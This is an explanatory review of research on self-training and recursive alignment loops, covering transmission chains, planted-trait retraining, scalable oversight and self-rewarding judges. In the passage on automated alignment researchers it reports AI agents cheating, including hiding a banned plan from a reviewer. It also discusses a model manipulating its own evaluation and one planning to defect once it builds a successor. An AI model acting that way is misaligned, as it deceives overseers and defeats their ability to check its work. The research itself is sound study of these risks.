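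These figures are close to the worst case because the experimenters excluded models that had begun to produce nonsense, then reported the stage of training with the highest harmfulness scores. Randomly generated harmless training prompts did not produce the effect, but harmless prompts chosen by a search procedure did. The loop also had no human involvement and none of the inspection Christiano planned. Even so, the result is strong evidence against assuming that imitating a well-behaved teacher preserves good behaviour by default. In the Qwen3 family, the effect grew with model size, up to 32 billion parameters.

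### When each AI system aligns the next

Some researchers now apply the induction to AI systems that do alignment research. They argue that if people align the first such system, and each system can align a slightly more capable successor, people never have to align a system far beyond their understanding. After the first round, success depends on how well each model aligns the next. Unlike Christiano's scheme, this version may not keep a person in every round.

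Smaller steps in capability make each round easier, but they also require more rounds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats each round as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to evade it, and looks for the number of steps that maximises the product of the overseer's chances of winning. On the chess rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. If oversight gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally capable model, and the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, the chance of success is 9 per cent in one step, 25 per cent in two, 33 per cent in four and 27 per cent in eight. These ratings are invented, but adding steps eventually lowers the chance of success whenever a step carries some risk even with no gap in ability.

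*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an attempt at one such step. Over 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 devised alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The 65 per cent result is impressive for so little data, although the search for a method was aimed at the same audit.

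In the main experiments of Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, agents based on Opus 4.8 worked on other companies' smaller models. The paper reports that 98 per cent of the methods the agents proposed against sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so a model's own outputs can also help to repair a value. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, including attempts to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer, but none of the confirmed attempts became a reported method.

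Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that people can already measure. They name three ways such a process could go wrong: a failure may be too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it, alignment may improve more slowly than capability because its tests take longer, and the automated researcher may manipulate its own evaluation. A reader commenting on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that the lag in alignment may be permanent, because people can use revenue or chip production to check whether capability has improved but have only fallible human judgement to check alignment.

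A model might also behave well until it has to build a successor. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, the writer considers a system that does six-month tasks safely but plans to defect once it has that responsibility. The writer thinks people might be able to detect such a plan. If they can't, good behavior on ordinary tasks provides little evidence about how the model will behave when it builds a successor, which is the task the induction depends on.

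### What the argument can establish without measurement

The induction alone shows only that if every round of a certain kind preserves a property, any number of those rounds will preserve it too. This gives developers a reason to examine single rounds closely instead of waiting to see how the hundredth model behaves, and one round that fails to preserve the property would refute the premise that every round does.

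Successful rounds are much weaker evidence. Even if rounds are independent and equally likely to fail, ten successes in a row are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent per round. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, as Clark's example assumes, would take about 3,000 successful rounds. Nobody is likely to run that many, so developers would need evidence from within each round, such as how close a model comes to complying with the harmful requests it refuses.

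Mathematicians have proved some results about goal preservation, but only for idealised agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats how goal-preservation requirements hold up as an open question when language models revise the process that improves them over long sequences of updates. If a round changes the mechanism that selects later successors, developers have to recheck any guarantee they established for the old one, and earlier clean rounds are weaker evidence about later ones.

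## Transmission-chain experiments with language models

In a transmission chain, each participant receives what the previous one produced, does something with it and passes on the result. With language models, experimenters can create a prompt-only chain by putting the previous output into the next model's prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. This takes the least compute of any way to observe many rounds of a loop, because it involves no training. Experimenters can also create a retraining chain by training the next model on the previous output, which makes the chain a full self-training loop.

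### Chains of people

In 2007 psychologists used chains of students to test the theorem that a chain of learners with a shared prior converges on that prior. Each of the 288 students learned from 50 examples to predict the height of one bar from the width of another. The student then answered 50 test questions without feedback, and those answers became the next student's examples. In the first student's examples, height rose with width, fell with width, followed a U-shaped curve or had no pattern. Each of these four starting points had eight chains of nine students.

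In 28 of the 32 chains, the students ended up with height rising in a straight line with width. Earlier work had found that people learn this rule most easily, so the psychologists had evidence of the bias that didn't depend on the chains' results. Three chains settled on a falling line instead, and one had not settled by the ninth student. Even a strong shared bias can take several rounds to erase a clear pattern, and all eight chains that began with the falling line passed it on at least once.

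### Recovering what a model expects

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains with GPT-4 in which only the prompt changed between rounds. In one task, the model reads a man's current age and predicts the age he will live to. A program then picks a random age between 1 and that prediction for the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds. By their estimate, predictions of lifespans settled after two rounds and predictions of film takings after eleven. GPT-4's results looked similar to human results where those existed, though for several tasks Zhu and Griffiths compared the two only by eye.

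They also ran a more demanding check. They used one set of chains to recover GPT-4's prior about how strongly one thing causes another, then compared how well different priors predicted the model's new causal judgements. For causes that produce an effect, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger than the flat prior's. The recovered prior fits the model, but it was only a little more useful than the flat one. Cui and Yu's doubts about the coin-tossing task are another reason for caution.

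The design also leaves out half of a self-training loop. GPT-4 made the inferences, but a program generated the data for the next round, so the results exclude any distortion GPT-4 would have introduced by writing the examples itself.

### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started each chain with one of 20 human-written texts. They told a model to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, then gave the output to a new copy of the same model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. They tested six models and ran each combination of text, instruction and model five times, which produced 1,800 chains. They only prompted the models, without training them. Automatic tools scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

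To see whether texts moved towards a common end point, or attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score x after 50 steps from its score at the start:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1-|s|$$

The attractor's position is the score that another 50 steps would leave unchanged. If positivity is scored from −1 to 1, and I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, the attractor is at 0.5 with a strength of 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 reaches about 0 after 50 steps and 0.29 after 100.

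All the fitted lines implied an attractor. The attractors were strongest for toxicity, with texts quickly converging to a narrow range of toxicity near zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, presumably because rephrasing leaves them less freedom. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them.

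Strength measures how little the final text depends on the starting text, so a high value doesn't prove convergence. If the final texts were scattered at random, regardless of where they began, the slope s would be zero and the strength would be 1, although nothing had converged. Establishing convergence also requires checking whether the final scores cluster. For toxicity, they clearly do. For positivity, the texts from the two Llama 3 models split into two groups, which a single attractor can't describe.

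The experiment gives good evidence that results after a single step can be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama 3 8B's was much less toxic. Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after training to follow instructions. That training seemed to strengthen the models' tendency to move towards low toxicity without much changing the level they moved towards, so at least part of the tendency existed before the training.

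Other relays changed meaning as well as tone. In the translation chains of *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), longer chains distorted news articles more, and adding languages or models often made the distortion worse. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) showed people either original texts or versions that had passed through 100 rewrites, and warns that readers may miss the changes or even reward them. If so, people who choose which model outputs to train on would be an unreliable check on this kind of drift. In *Stance Drift* (2026), nine models conveyed a writer's position on 112 propositions, and all nine exaggerated the position more often than they softened it. Adding two reflection steps turned some of the exaggerations into reversals.

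### Chains with a planted hint

Unlike Perez and colleagues, who had to discover which way their chains would go, Ren and colleagues introduced a bias themselves. They used a prompt-only task about a light and five objects, in which a rule labels each object as turning the light on, not turning it on ("off"), or having an undetermined effect. Each copy of the model reads some examples, states a rule and uses it to write new examples, and the next copy sees only those new examples. To create the bias, they named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction is irrelevant to the light, but it made models more likely to label the screen "off".

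Stronger hints moved the chains towards "off" faster. When the examples provided little evidence against the hint, "off" became practically certain at five of the six hint strengths. Stronger evidence slowed or prevented this, as the theory predicts.

In another version, the eight original examples fitted two rules equally well, one that labelled the screen "off" and one that labelled it differently. Some chains only copied. In others, a program checked the model's rule against the eight examples each round and reported mistakes. The table shows the results after the last round.

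| Model | Examples predicted correctly (of 8), copying only | Chains with screen "off" | Examples predicted correctly, with outside check | Chains with screen "off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 4.8 | 70% | 7.7 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 5.6 | 80% | 7.4 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 | 90% | 7.5 | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 | 20% | 6.5 | 30% |

The percentages come from few chains, so a difference of ten points means little. But the check clearly made the rules more accurate without reducing the bias, since a rule with the screen "off" passes it. Ren and colleagues treated this bias as desirable and counted the result as a success. A developer who filters a self-training loop for correct answers could likewise improve accuracy without reducing flattery.

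Having the model check its own rules also improved accuracy, but by less. The effect on the bias varied between models. The share of "off" fell from 70 to 40 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 and from 90 to 60 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, but rose from 80 to 95 per cent for the newer GPT-3.5.

In further prompt-only chains, models read 20 acronyms and wrote 20 more. Language models favour common words, and the share of common words rose quickly. Chains that began with 4 common words among the 20 acronyms ended with 94 per cent common words, and those that began with 2 ended with 44 per cent. Passing on only uncommon acronyms held the final share to 35 per cent, averaged over five starting mixtures, compared with 85 per cent without selection. By Ren and colleagues' own figures, this was a small rise from the starting average of 30 per cent, although they write that selection pushed the share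 below its starting level.

The last experiment updated the model's weights by training Llama-2-7B with DPO on its own answers, with another language model judging which answer to each prompt was most helpful and which was least. The answers became much longer than those of a model trained only by SFT or by ordinary RLHF, and they kept getting longer as their rated helpfulness improved. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while reducing helpfulness only slightly, but insisting very strongly on brevity made the answers significantly less helpful.

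Ren and colleagues present this as iterated learning amplifying a bias. A simpler explanation is that the judge had a constant bias towards long answers, in which case the growth formula accounts for the result without the model's prior. To separate the two explanations, they would need another run with a judge that ignores length.

### Ten rounds of retraining on generated text

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a longer retraining chain with two models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They used a restarted loop with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In each of ten rounds, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages for the next round's training.

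The researchers measured how systematically grammar follows meaning. "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The firm sent a bill to the client" describe similar events and have the same grammatical pattern. In text where similar meanings usually share a pattern, sentences that differ more in meaning also tend to differ more in grammatical form. The score is the rank correlation between these two kinds of difference. Human writing scores about 0.43.

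Guo and colleagues predicted that structure would first increase and then decay unless something in the loop rewarded successful communication. The naming task had done this in the simulation that Ren and colleagues repeated. Guo and colleagues used a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, in place of a listener. It scored each passage on whether the text contained the answers to questions about it, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary kept its meaning. One version of the loop kept the highest-scoring 70 per cent of passages, and another kept a random 70 per cent.

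| Round | No filter | Random filter | Task filter | No filter, highly regular starting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The contrast between the filters is the most convincing result, because both discard the same amount of text. Scores were nearly the same with Mistral-7B, and also when Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, did the filtering. The early rise is less certain. It also happens when the starting text is highly regular, so Guo and colleagues argue that it can't come from training cleaning up messy text. But the rise with highly regular text is only 0.02, and the final scores of the five unfiltered runs with ordinary text spanned 0.04.

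The five runs also became more alike over the rounds, which points to a shared bias rather than sampling error. Guo and colleagues identify this bias with the model's prior. Their sampling settings may explain part of it, because those settings favoured probable words in every round. The final score fell to 0.24 when the settings favoured probable words more strongly, but only to 0.37 when they did so less strongly.

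The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions retained 32 per cent of their original variety, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared several rounds before plain statements. Rare irregular verbs became regular by the third round, with "wrung" becoming "wringed", while "went" lasted until the tenth.

### From language to values

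The loss of rare constructions fits the prediction that repeated imitation puts rarely needed cautions at risk. The filter result is harder to apply to values. Structure survived because the tasks depended on it, since a garbled passage is hard to summarise. But a flattering passage can be easy to summarise, so the same filter would not protect against flattery, just as the check on rules did not remove the bias about the screen. Guo and colleagues suggest that their principle explains why constitutional training and self-play succeed where plain self-training degrades. They tested neither method, and keeping text well formed would not show that values had stayed the same.

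The retraining evidence closest to values concerns politics. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained small models on generated political tweets, starting each round from a fresh base model. The share of politically neutral tweets rose, though nearly all the tweets were still about politics. In chains that used the same base model throughout, the final political lean depended slightly on the model. Falcon3-1B's chain seemed to lean further left than the others, and Llama-3.2-1B's less far left. This fits the idea that a loop restarted from the base model each round moves towards that model's own leanings. The shift towards neutrality is the opposite of the exaggeration in *Stance Drift*, but relaying somebody's opinion is a different task from writing new tweets. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting whether a loop will moderate a model's opinions.

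### What a prompt-only chain can predict about training

Some theoretical work supports treating a prompt as a kind of temporary training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that, for a simplified version of the network layers in a language model, reading a context has the same effect as making a small change to the weights and leaving the context out. But this change may differ from the one that training on the same text would produce, and it lasts only while the prompt is present. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) lists Bayesian updating and an implicit form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training, among the proposed explanations.

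The amount of data also differs. Ren and colleagues passed on 20 acronyms per round, while Guo and colleagues passed on up to 50,000 passages. With so few examples in the prompt, the model's own biases have much more influence, so a prompt-only chain probably exaggerates how fast a retraining loop would change. When Guo and colleagues cut their passages to 5,000 per round, structure peaked after one or two rounds instead of three, which is consistent with smaller samples producing faster change.

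A prompt-only chain should be most informative about a restarted loop, because both pass on only data. It takes little compute and can suggest which way the original model is biased. It can't show changes that build up in the weights of a continual loop, or how training on one subject alters behaviour on another. To study those effects, experimenters have to retrain the model and test it on questions unrelated to the training data.

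## Experiments that plant a trait and retrain the model on its own outputs

Roe and colleagues at the University of Chicago planted seven traits in language models and retrained the models on their own outputs, testing more than a thousand models in all. They describe the process as mostly idempotent, meaning that repeating it mostly has no further effect.

### The traits and the training

The seven traits were sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, misalignment and "bliss", a mystical, effusive tone. The examples used to plant them were blatant. In one, a user who feels invisible receives the reply "You are seen—the Spiral sees all." The experimenters chose this exaggerated set-up because they had seen no amplification under milder conditions.

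The test questions were more ordinary. One question for misalignment, which the researchers planted with reckless financial advice, was what to do with a wallet found on the ground. Pessimism about Nvidia seemed too narrow to last many rounds, so the questions and scoring for that trait measured general caution. One of those questions was whether a lunch left in a hot car was still safe to eat.

The experimenters scored each answer by averaging the ratings GPT-4o-mini might have given it, weighted by their probabilities. They adjusted the number of planted examples for each model and trait so that the trait's starting strength in the seed models ranged from very weak to a score above 80.

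The researchers trained the models in three settings. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, both already trained to follow instructions, on answers to requests for advice. In the second, four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters learned from whole documents, as they would from web text. The current model wrote each document by continuing a neutral opening such as "Teenager wins national science competition". These two settings normally used a restarted loop. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO) on Qwen3-4B, in restarted and continual versions.

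### Imitation mostly preserved or weakened the traits

Under SFT, traits usually stayed level or faded. The bliss score stayed fairly constant when each round passed 250 or 1,000 answers to the next, and with enough planted examples the trait lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. Traits grew only in isolated combinations of settings. For example, superstitious optimism grew in Qwen3-4B when the seed model had learned from 24 planted examples and each round passed on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 planted examples, the score fell to nearly zero by the sixth round.

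Of the 270 runs that used documents, 12 met the 15-point definition of amplification. Five involved bliss, five caution and two misalignment. In the examples from Qwen3-32B, traits grew when each round passed on 30 documents but not when it passed on 50. Changing the training settings usually turned growth into decay, but several altered runs still amplified the trait, so the original cases were probably not all flukes.

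Chance could account for much of this pattern. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers show a trait, and each new model shows it in exactly the same share of answers as its training data. With 30 answers per round, sampling error alone typically shifts the share by 17 points over four rounds, and pushes about one run in five past the 15-point threshold. With 1,000 answers, the typical shift is 3 points. This would explain why growth appeared in small data sets and disappeared in larger ones. But sampling error should raise a trait about as often as it lowers it, and decay was much more common in these experiments, so something else must also have been lowering the traits.

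### Repeating the runs that amplified

Roe and colleagues reran some of the amplifying SFT runs with new random numbers, ten times for each combination of settings. In one set of reruns they kept the original seed model and changed only the later rounds, and in another they also retrained the seed model. With the original seed model, one case of superstitious optimism amplified again in none of the ten reruns, and one case of sycophancy did in five of ten. The table gives the totals for all the repeated cases.

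| Trait | Amplified again, same seed model | Amplified again, retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia pessimism (scored as caution) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted loop | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual loop | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

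Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successful reruns. The other traits grew again in only 7 of 110 reruns, which suggests that their growth in most of the original runs was due to luck.

The hopelessness results need another explanation, because hopelessness grew in most runs from the same seed model. The amount of training may explain this. Where the settings are given, the seed model had learned from 16 hopeless examples, while later rounds used 40 or 70 answers. A successor could therefore train on more hopeless answers than the seed model had, even if many of the 40 or 70 were normal. The seed model's hopelessness score was very sensitive to the number of planted examples. It was just over 5 with 14 examples, over 40 with 16, and over 80 with 18.

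The same sensitivity makes the results for retrained seed models less informative than they look. When the experimenters retrained a seed model with new random numbers, it often failed to acquire the trait. Its score then stayed near that of the original model, so the loop had little to amplify. The near-total failure of these reruns shows that planting a faint trait is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about what happens to a trait once a model has it.

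### Preference training with a built-in push

In the main DPO experiment, Roe and colleagues always labeled the newest model's answers as preferred over the original model's, as a simplified version of a company whose users always prefer the latest release. No judge compared the answers for quality. Any difference from the original model counted as an improvement, so training favored the planted trait as soon as it made the two models' answers differ.

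Planting the trait took 100 pairs of answers, and each later round used 40 to 160 pairs. In the continual loop, bliss rose strongly, and so did superstitious optimism in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. Some runs ended at an extreme level. Even in this design, misanthropy rose only moderately and misalignment hardly rose at all.

The traits also started out weak, with scores after planting close to the original model's. Under SFT, seed models that scored near the original level almost never developed the trait, whereas continual DPO could strengthen a trait that had barely shown up in answers to the test questions.

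When each round restarted from the original model, neither superstitious optimism nor misanthropy rose significantly under the usual settings. The one exception combined a large set of pairs per round with a constant learning rate, so training adjustments were not scaled down as the round went on. Superstitious optimism then rose until the second round and stopped. The paper's main text calls this amplification, while an appendix describes similar runs as having slightly higher scores that mostly persisted.

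In another continual version, the chosen answers came from one round's model and the rejected answers from the previous round's model. Traits still grew reliably, so the rejected answers did not have to come from the original model, as long as the newer answers showed more of the trait than the older ones.

A rough model fits all these results. Suppose one round of DPO can raise a trait 8 points above its level in the weights that round starts from, provided that the chosen answers show more of the trait than the rejected ones. A continual loop gains 40 points in five rounds. A restarted loop begins each round from the original weights, so it never gets more than 8 points above the original level. If more pairs and a constant learning rate increased the gain per round to 20 points, the restarted loop would rise 20 points and stay there. These numbers are invented, and real gains would shrink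 as scores approached the maximum.

Traits grew reliably only under continual training, which carries the weights forward, and with a preference that kept pushing in the same direction. When the experimenters continually trained on documents, also with Qwen3-4B, they found no significant amplification. Under SFT, hopelessness grew about as often in the restarted loop as in the continual one.

The experiment assumes that real users have this preference but doesn't test it. People comparing two releases might like the newer one for its accuracy and dislike its mystical tone, which would weaken or reverse the push on the trait. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for steady growth, because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. Their paper reports DPO results for bliss, superstitious optimism, misanthropy and misalignment, but not for sycophancy.

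### What growth did to the quality of the answers

Amplification usually made the writing worse. Besides the model that wrote little except lucky emojis, SFT produced hopeless models that repeated apologies or echoed the user's question. With documents, misaligned text became short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since a developer is unlikely to release such a model.

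The protection is weaker under continual DPO. GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the amplified models as fairly coherent, although their sentences had become much shorter by the fourth round. The experimenters also estimated the average number of plausible next words a model had to choose from. In the runs they examined for superstitious optimism, this number at first rose along with the trait, but it later dropped sharply in three runs, all with large data sets and a low β. Coherence also collapsed in those three runs. A trait can therefore grow for a time without the loss of variety that marks model collapse.

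Sycophancy is a more troubling exception because the sycophantic models stayed fluent even under SFT. The most sycophantic ones used stock phrases of praise but still wrote readable answers endorsing stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A coherence score would not reliably catch these answers, and some users might like them.

### How the results compare with the theory of chains

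Iterated-learning theory predicts that a restarted loop will lose a planted trait, because the trait is unlikely under the original model's prior. In the experiments, traits that faded generally fell back towards the original model's level, which fits the prediction.

The theory also explains why more data preserved a trait, since a chain converges more slowly when each round passes on more answers. Suppose every learner has a prior of 5 per cent for a trait, each answer points to the right hypothesis 90 per cent of the time, and learners sample from their posterior. If the first learner has the trait, the chance that the learner ten rounds later also has it is 5 per cent with one answer per round, 13 per cent with three, 51 per cent with five and 96 per cent with ten. In all four chains the chance eventually falls to 5 per cent, but an experiment that stopped after ten rounds would find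 that the trait decayed with one answer per round and persisted with ten.

For the same reason, the results don't imply that larger training runs would remove a planted flaw. The experiments used single-turn prompts, two model families and at most about a thousand examples per round. Roe and colleagues saw diminishing returns when they used ten or a hundred times as much data, but warn that this may not hold for training on web-scale text.

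These results are weak evidence against the claim by Ren and colleagues that iterated training is guaranteed to amplify bias, because the claim concerns bias already in the prior and most of the planted traits were nearly absent from the original models. Sycophancy comes closest to a test, since both models used for SFT scored about 20 for it before any planting. When retraining the seed model failed to add more, scores apparently stayed flat, with no sign that the loop was amplifying the existing tendency. But the scores were noisy, and six or so rounds may be too few to detect slow growth. An earlier experiment did find that a political bias grew when GPT-2 was repeatedly retrained on its own text.

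A continual loop has no fixed prior to return to, and under pure imitation the theory predicts only random drift. DPO instead pushes the model in a particular direction, and the convergence theorem does not cover the growth in bliss that it caused. The final level of bliss was far from anything the original model favoured, so the growth was not convergence to a prior.

### A hidden trait over ten rounds

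No direct replication of the Chicago experiments seems to have appeared by early October 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran three restarted chains for ten rounds. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then had each model continue sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, so later models in the chain never trained on any words about owls.

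The trait faded but did not disappear. The planted models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their first successors did so in 56 per cent of answers and the tenth-round models in 21 per cent, while the original model never did in 300 attempts. This agrees with the decay Roe and colleagues found, but its shape is harder to reconcile with a simple two-hypothesis chain, in which the excess over the prior shrinks by the same factor every round. In the owl chains, the proportion lost each round fell. Models kept an average of 86 per cent of the previous round's owl mentions between the first and fifth rounds, and 93 per cent between the fifth and tenth.

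Vo and colleagues say that ten rounds are too few to distinguish slow decay to zero from decay that levels off above zero. They also selected two of the three chains because unusually many of the planted models' outputs passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

Measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that scores based only on answers can miss a trait. The models had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a short standing instruction placed before the conversation. When the experimenters removed it, the tenth-round models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the trait. The experimenters then took the average difference in activity between a tenth-round model and the original, and added it to the original model's activity as it wrote. At the strongest setting, still without the system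 prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers.

A trait that no longer shows up on twelve test questions might therefore still be present in the weights and reappear in another context. It is unknown whether such a model would pass the trait on. Vo and colleagues propose continuing a chain after the trait has stopped showing. Separately, they propose repeating their experiment with continual preference training to see whether a hidden trait can grow. The second test seems especially worthwhile because continual DPO has already amplified traits that barely showed at the start.

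## Experiments with models that judge their own answers

In the preference training that made planted traits grow, the experimenters simply labelled the newest model's answers as better. In a self-rewarding loop, the model labels the answers itself, so a bias in its judgement affects both what the next model writes and how it judges answers.

### How self-rewarding works

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University built such a loop. They started with Llama 2 70B, which could then only continue text, and used SFT to train it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contains a question, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote the justifications and scores, but the experimenters kept them only when the resulting ranking of answers agreed with a human ranking,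 so the first judge learned indirectly from human preferences.

Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts that resemble the human ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the experimenters average the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO. If their scores are equal, the experimenters discard the pair.
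5. DPO trains the current model further on these pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Yuan and colleagues trained a model in a repeating loop. They count three iterations, but the first was supervised fine-tuning on human data, so the model trained on its own verdicts only twice, first with 3,964 preference pairs and then with 6,942.

The training loop still relied on outside input. The model that wrote the prompts never changed, and the experimenters decided when to stop training by having Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare successive versions. The scoring instructions also introduced preferences. An answer earned its fourth point by being clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective and addressing the question comprehensively, so the judge was told to reward a certain style and thoroughness, regardless of its own leanings. The choice of instructions greatly affected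 how often the judge agreed with people. A model without the judging examples agreed with them on 65 per cent of pairs when it used this prompt, but on only 27 per cent when it used another five-point prompt.

### What changed over the rounds

The table shows three measures. GPT-4 judged the win rates, and the lengths are relative to the first model's.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
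|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT on human data | 9.9% | 100 | 78.7% |
| After one self-judged round | 15.4% | 142 | 80.4% |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.4% | 234 | 81.7% |

This was a strong result for early 2024, given how little human data the model used, and the model beat several well-known commercial models on the same leaderboard. But answer length grew by 42 per cent in the first self-judged round and 64 per cent in the second, so the growth was still accelerating when the experiment stopped. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of the apparent gain. In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the later models again did better. This is some evidence of real improvement, although length can sway people too.

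The gains were small in mathematics and logical reasoning, and scores on some knowledge tests fell. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the score dropped from 35.5 to 31.9 per cent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge. They also found that adding only the good answers to the training data, without rejected ones for contrast, did not help.

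The judge also improved slightly, although the later rounds included no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues had hoped for this "virtuous circle", though they expected the gains to level off. However, average agreement can hide a bias. A judge that disagrees with people on 18 per cent of pairs could be making scattered mistakes or choosing the longer answer nearly every time, and only scattered mistakes would tend to cancel out in training.

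A later extension, meta-rewarding, trains the model's judging directly. The model writes several verdicts on the same answer and compares them to pick the better one, and DPO trains it on pairs of verdicts as well as pairs of answers. This could correct careless scoring, but it seems less likely to correct a consistent preference in the model's judgments, because the same model produces and assesses the verdicts.

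### Do judges favour their own writing?

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measured self-preference with conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. Bias was the rate at which a judge agreed with people who preferred the judge's own answer, minus the rate at which it agreed with people who preferred the other model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5 per cent of the time in the first case and 42.5 per cent in the second, giving it a bias of 0.52, the largest among eight models. Two smaller models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, were also clearly biased, while three others slightly underrated their own answers.

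The figure for GPT-4 probably overstates its self-preference, because the measure can mislead when one model is much better than its rivals. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 per cent of the comparisons used in the calculation. Suppose its answer is actually better in 95 per cent of comparisons, and people choose the worse answer in 10 per cent. A judge that never makes a mistake would then agree with 99 per cent of people's choices in GPT-4's favour, but only 32 per cent of their choices against it, because most of those would be errors. The judge's measured bias would be 0.67, even though it had no self-preference. A better test would check whether judges unrelated to GPT-4 favour its answers just as strongly.

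The evidence on familiarity is more convincing. Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each answer, which is low when a model finds the text easy to predict. Most of the open models they tested favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and about equally whether or not they had written it. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so a general preference for familiar text would look like self-preference. Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed the same preference for familiar text. Perplexities for GPT-4 were unavailable, so it remains open whether familiarity explains its score.

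If familiarity is the cause, replacing the judge with another model may not help much, because similar answers will be familiar to models that learned from similar text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which an answer is very predictable. Training a model on its own judgments could also strengthen its preference for familiar answers, although the OLMo-2 and Zephyr judges' preference for predictable text hardly grew during training.

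### Overrating that grows with revision

In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues studied how models judge their own answers over ten steps, without training any weights. A model writes an answer, criticises it, revises it, and keeps the revision only if it scores the revision higher than the previous answer. They defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over all the answers. Translations are scored from −25 to 0, and a major error loses five points.

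One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation −11. GPT-4 then revised the translation twice, changing only phrases such as "at this point" and "he added". The rats still had diabetes and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now rated the translation perfect.

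GPT-4's average self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 over ten steps, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, measured against a human rater's scores on 50 Yoruba sentences. The translations did not measurably improve, although an automatic tool rated them as more fluent and easier to understand. GPT-3.5's self-bias started at 19.6 and rose only to 21.9, perhaps because it had little room left on the scale.

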